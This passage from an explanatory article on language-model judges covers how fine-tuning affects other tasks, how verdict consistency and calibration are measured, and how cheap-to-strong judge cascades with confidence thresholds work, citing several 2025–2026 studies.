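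Fine-tuning for one task also changed the models' performance on others in ways that were hard to predict. Training on product reviews made Llama 2 worse at deciding whether one sentence implies another, while training on news summaries made it better. The damage was clearest when Yang and colleagues asked models trained on classification to write a summary or a question. The models mostly wrote a classification label instead, and their scores fell almost to zero.

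Part of the problem was the prompt layout. The prompts for all the tasks began with the same symbols, which may have led the models to treat every request as the task they had trained on. With more distinct layouts, the model trained on product reviews could write summaries again, but still not questions. This suggests that it had kept some of its writing ability even when it returned only labels.

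Yang and colleagues tried putting demonstrations in the training prompts, which had worked well for Bornschein and colleagues. On classification, this usually did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, both on familiar data and on new datasets. They suspect that the models copied labels from the demonstrations instead of basing their answers on the case. The two studies' results may conflict because Yang and colleagues used 2,000 labels and the same training settings for every task, while Bornschein and colleagues used about 150 labels and chose the settings for each task separately. The method did help Yang and colleagues' classification models keep their ability to write longer text.

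Losing the ability to write summaries does no harm to a judge that only accepts or rejects answers, but the loss matters more if the judge must also explain its verdicts or apply a new criterion from its prompt. With LoRA, the user can remove the added matrices to restore the original model for tasks other than judging.

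## Consistency and confidence of the verdicts

Two judges with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to users. One may reverse its verdict when the user swaps the order of the two responses or rewords the rubric. It may also contradict itself across a set of answers, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Or it may be as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which verdicts to check.

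A judge can pass the first two tests and still be wrong. Suppose it always prefers the longer answer, and three chatbots, asked who discovered penicillin, answer "Fleming", "Louis Pasteur" and "Marie Curie, in Paris". The judge prefers Curie to Pasteur and Pasteur to Fleming, whatever the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. Its ranking contains no contradiction, but the only right answer comes last. If it gives every verdict a probability of 0.99, its confidence doesn't reveal the error either.

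### Measuring inconsistency without labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sage, which tests the first two properties without human labels. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may declare a tie.

The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of the 15 pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking without contradictions.

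The six answers in the easy set come from models of very different ability, while those in the hard set all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the instability (lower is better) of six fine-tuned judges and the models they started from.

| Fine-tuned judge | Easy: base model | Easy: fine-tuned | Hard: base model | Hard: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 3B | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.687 | 0.490 |
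| JudgeLRM 3B | 0.530 | 0.515 | 0.687 | 0.757 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 0.429 | 0.213 | 0.815 | 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM 7B | 0.429 | 0.369 | 0.815 | 0.643 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.399 | 0.368 | 0.765 | 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.573 | 0.440 |

Fine-tuning made every judge more consistent on the easy set, and all but JudgeLRM 3B more consistent on the hard set. JudgeLRM 3B was trained by reinforcement learning, and Feng and colleagues suspect that it picked up biases from its training data. Some judges remained quite inconsistent after fine-tuning. M-Prometheus 3B was roughly as inconsistent as a coin toss, which would score about 0.5, on the easy set before training and on the hard set after it.

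These judges also had far more training data than most users could collect. The M-Prometheus models, for instance, trained on 480,000 examples. Qwen3-4B, a newer general model with 4 billion weights and no training as a judge, roughly matched Skywork-Critic on the easy set (0.126) and beat it on the hard one (0.388). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.072 and 0.250. Someone with an old, inconsistent judge may therefore gain as much by replacing the model as by training it.

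The second measure adds surprisingly little information. Every conflicting pair needs at least one changed verdict, so the number of changes is at least 15 times the instability score. For M-Prometheus 3B on the easy set, that minimum was 3.68 and the measured value was 3.74. Most of the contradictions in these rankings come from verdicts that depend on the order of the responses, and few come from circular preferences.

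Prompting can also make a judge more consistent. When the judge wrote a rubric for each question and then applied it to all 15 pairs, instability fell by 16%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that judges otherwise change their criteria from one pair to the next. They did not test demonstrations, which might have a similar effect because they also stay fixed from pair to pair. But a prompted judge's verdicts can change with the choice of demonstrations, as the experiments on label balance showed.

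### Stable scores that disagree with people

Across 13 general chat models, instability on Sage had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on a benchmark with known answers. Consistency is therefore a useful clue when choosing between such models. If a judge gives conflicting verdicts on a pair, at least one must be wrong, but matching verdicts can also be wrong.

The two local judges that Tiwari tested in September 2026 were consistent but agreed only weakly with human raters. Each judge scored every response three times with the same prompt. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations, because the nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

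Repeating an identical prompt is a much easier test than swapping the order of two responses, because a model that always picks its most probable token should repeat itself almost every time, however poor its judgement. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the need for human labels, since a judge that has learned a labeller's habit will apply it consistently.

### Reading confidence from label probabilities

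A judge that returns only a label reveals its confidence in the probabilities behind that label. The user adds up the probabilities of the permitted labels and divides the largest by the total:

confidence = max p(y) / Σ p(y′)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.72 to "accept" and 0.08 to "reject", with the rest on other words, its confidence in "accept" is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. This takes no extra computation, but it requires a model or provider that shows token probabilities. Labels such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" start with the same token, so the user must multiply that token's probability by those of the tokens that follow.

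When a judge rates answers on a scale, its probabilities for all the scores are more informative than its most likely score alone. Suppose its most likely score for each of two answers is 7, but it puts most of the remaining probability on 8 for the first and on 5 for the second. The answers tie on most likely score, but the first has a higher probability-weighted average. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, the average did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama 3.1 8B scored responses one at a time without reasoning, using the average raised accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3%.

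Reasoning before the verdict makes these probabilities much less useful. Once the model has written "so the answer is wrong", it will almost certainly write "reject" next, however uncertain it was at the start. Its real uncertainty lies in which argument it happened to write. Suppose it argues for acceptance 60% of the time and then accepts with probability 0.98, and otherwise argues against and accepts with probability 0.02. Its overall probability of accepting is

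0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.596

A single run would show 0.98 or 0.02, and a reader couldn't tell from either number how close the case was. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* reports that reasoning narrowed GPT-4o's score probabilities in this way, reducing their average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The user can instead run a reasoning judge ten times and count the verdicts, which takes ten times as much compute. Asking the judge to state its confidence takes less compute, but the stated confidence tends to be too high. A third option is a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts from the model's internal state whether its verdict is right. Training a probe requires labels and access to the model's internals. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained theirs on thousands of labelled pairs.

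### Calibration after each kind of adaptation

Radharapu and colleagues also compared three chat models with fine-tuned versions from a family of judges called J1. The J1 judges were trained with reinforcement learning rather than SFT, and all six models reasoned before giving a verdict. The table shows the expected calibration error of their stated confidence on two sets of pairs with right answers and one set of human preferences. The second set is JudgeBench, which contains hard reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and coding problems.

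| Model | Right answers: prompted | Right answers: J1 | JudgeBench: prompted | JudgeBench: J1 | Preferences: prompted | Preferences: J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.166 | 0.188 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.113 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.074 | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 0.120 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that training changed accuracy but left calibration about the same. That describes Qwen well, but the smaller Llama became less well calibrated on all three sets. On the first set, probes cut calibration error to between 0.018 and 0.075 for all six models, a bigger improvement than training produced anywhere in the table.

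*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) found that accuracy usually rose with the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, while calibration error changed erratically and sometimes increased. A user who adds examples until accuracy stops improving may therefore end up with a judge whose confidence is less trustworthy than before.

Their remedy, CalibFormer, also uses the demonstrations as a small test set. The model reads them in order and predicts each label before seeing it, much as Bornschein and colleagues' models did during training. If it was 95% confident on average but got only 14 of 20 right, its confidence in the next verdict should be lowered. CalibFormer is a small network that learns how much to lower it. It was trained on three models and ten classification tasks, then worked on other models and tasks without further training.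 Calibration error fell from 18.3% to 6.1% on Phi-4-mini with demonstrations chosen by similarity, and from 12.2% to 4.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash with random ones.

The two studies used different tasks and measured confidence differently, so they don't show which adaptation method gives better calibration. Gong and colleagues found much lower calibration error in a fine-tuned model than in a prompted one, but they prompted a different model and gave it no examples. Developers often don't measure calibration. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 all learned from the verdicts of language-model judges, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that the reports on these models don't state whether the judges' scores were calibrated.

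### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cascade sends a cheap judge's less certain cases to a stronger one, as Huang and colleagues did with JudgeLM and GPT-4. It needs the first judge's wrong verdicts to tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. The confidence need not be well calibrated, because if it is always 10 points too high, the user can raise the threshold by 10 points. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for useless confidence.

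In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. The stronger judge in the cascade was GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the accuracy of each judge alone, in percent.

| Task | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences (RewardBench) | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems with right answers (JudgeBench) | 78.6 | 93.1 |
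| Answers checked against supplied evidence | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Final answers checked against a reference | 94.0 | 96.7 |

JEV cost $0.044 per thousand verdicts and GPT-6 about $12, or 277 times as much. JEV did about as well as GPT-6 when the verdict was evident from the text, as in the trivia task, but worse when judging required working out an answer in mathematics, code or logic. Its confidence reflected this difference. On the 3,744 public cases where JEV was at least 90% confident, it scored 94.7% and GPT-6 scored 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV scored 67.7% and GPT-6 scored 75.0%.

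JEV judges each pair in both orders, and the cascade averages the two probabilities for each response. If JEV gives response A 0.96 when A comes first and 0.70 when A comes second, the average is 0.83. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the pair goes to GPT-6, which judges it without seeing JEV's verdict. Averaging lowers confidence when the two orders disagree, although JEV rarely needed this protection. It had been at least 90% confident on only three of the 95 pairs where changing the order changed its verdict. Rewording the rubric changed four of 48 verdicts, and repeating the same request changed none of 96.

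Li and colleagues set the threshold using 96 labelled pairs, then tested the cascade on 1,610 others. It scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. It sent 31.5% of the pairs to GPT-6, including 85% of those JEV had got wrong. The cascade could outscore GPT-6, its stronger member, because JEV gave confident, correct verdicts on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong.

In an earlier version of the study, the cascade kept 99.4% of GPT-6's accuracy at 57% of the cost. That version used 510 of the 1,610 pairs, and the cascade scored 92.5% on them to GPT-6's 93.1%. JudgeBench supplied about half of the 510 pairs but a sixth of the full set, so the mix of cases explains most of the change between versions. The cascade beat GPT-6 by 1.3 points at 27% of the cost on RewardBench, but trailed it by 0.7 points at 67% of the cost on JudgeBench.

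### Setting the threshold

The same threshold can be wasteful on one task and careless on another, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing it with about 100 labels from the user's own cases. For each labelled case, the user records d, which is 1 if only the cascade would be right, −1 if only the stronger judge would be, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues choose the threshold that sends the fewest cases onward while satisfying

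average d − 1.645 s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here, s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of labels. The condition requires a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. In simulations, thresholds chosen from the average alone lost more than two points 40% to 50% of the time, regardless of the number of labels. Thresholds chosen with the pessimistic estimate and about 100 labels lost that much about 5% of the time.

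In a further test of the procedure on 570 pairs from two new sets of hard problems, JEV scored 76.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.2%. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but sent it 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. A weak first judge with reliable confidence makes the cascade more expensive but not less accurate.

A first judge that is confidently wrong lowers accuracy. JEV's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.76 when the worse of two responses was also the more elaborately written. It was 0.498 on long answers with no reference or evidence. All three judges tested on those answers were close to guessing but reported average confidence above 90%, a problem that no choice of threshold can fix.

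### Supplying the first judge

Fine-tuning is a natural way to make a judge like JEV, because supervised fine-tuning on labels teaches a model to give a verdict without reasoning first. Li and colleagues tested nine open judges fine-tuned from Qwen3.8-27B to make decisions. These judges scored 85.2% to 89.0% on the public cases, and JEV scored 88.3%. The same Qwen model without that fine-tuning or any demonstrations scored 83.5%. Its confidence was also worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73.

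Reasoning seems to improve accuracy about as much as training does. When Qwen3.8-27B could reason briefly before answering, it averaged 88.4% on the same cases, but it took about 1.5 seconds per verdict, while most of the open judges took under 0.2 seconds. Training may have mainly made the model faster at a given accuracy, which is what is required of the first judge in a cascade, but Li and colleagues did not test these open judges in one.

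A small chat model with a few demonstrations could fill the same role if its provider shows label probabilities. The demonstrations could also help correct its confidence, as they do in CalibFormer. But their effect on small judges is hard to predict. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), five demonstrations per criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three small models. For a fourth, agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. The test had only 44 cases, so a user would need to repeat it on their own cases.

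Whether it is fine-tuned or taught with in-context examples, the first judge in a cascade must be good enough to decide some cases without the second. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a weak first judge agreed with the stronger one on only 34% to 66% of cases, and the cascade sent 92% to 100% of cases to the stronger judge. Choosing those cases at random would have worked about as well. The two judges must also make different mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a related study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), in which the other language models repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so a cascade couldn't correct them. In that study, the cascade mostly saved money, matching the best single judge at less than half the cost on seven sets of cases.

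The labels for setting the threshold should not come from the training file or the prompt. A fine-tuned judge is likely to be more accurate and more confident on cases it trained on, so those cases would understate how often its verdicts need checking. A user with 150 labels who sets aside 100 for the threshold has 50 left to teach the judge.

The stronger judge also has to be able to apply the user's standard. GPT-6 was a good second judge for Li and colleagues because the right verdicts didn't depend on private criteria. But on the school exam answers, a small fine-tuned model agreed with the markers better than GPT-4.1 did. Sending the small model's uncertain cases to GPT-4.1 could have made the scores worse, so those cases should go to a human marker instead.
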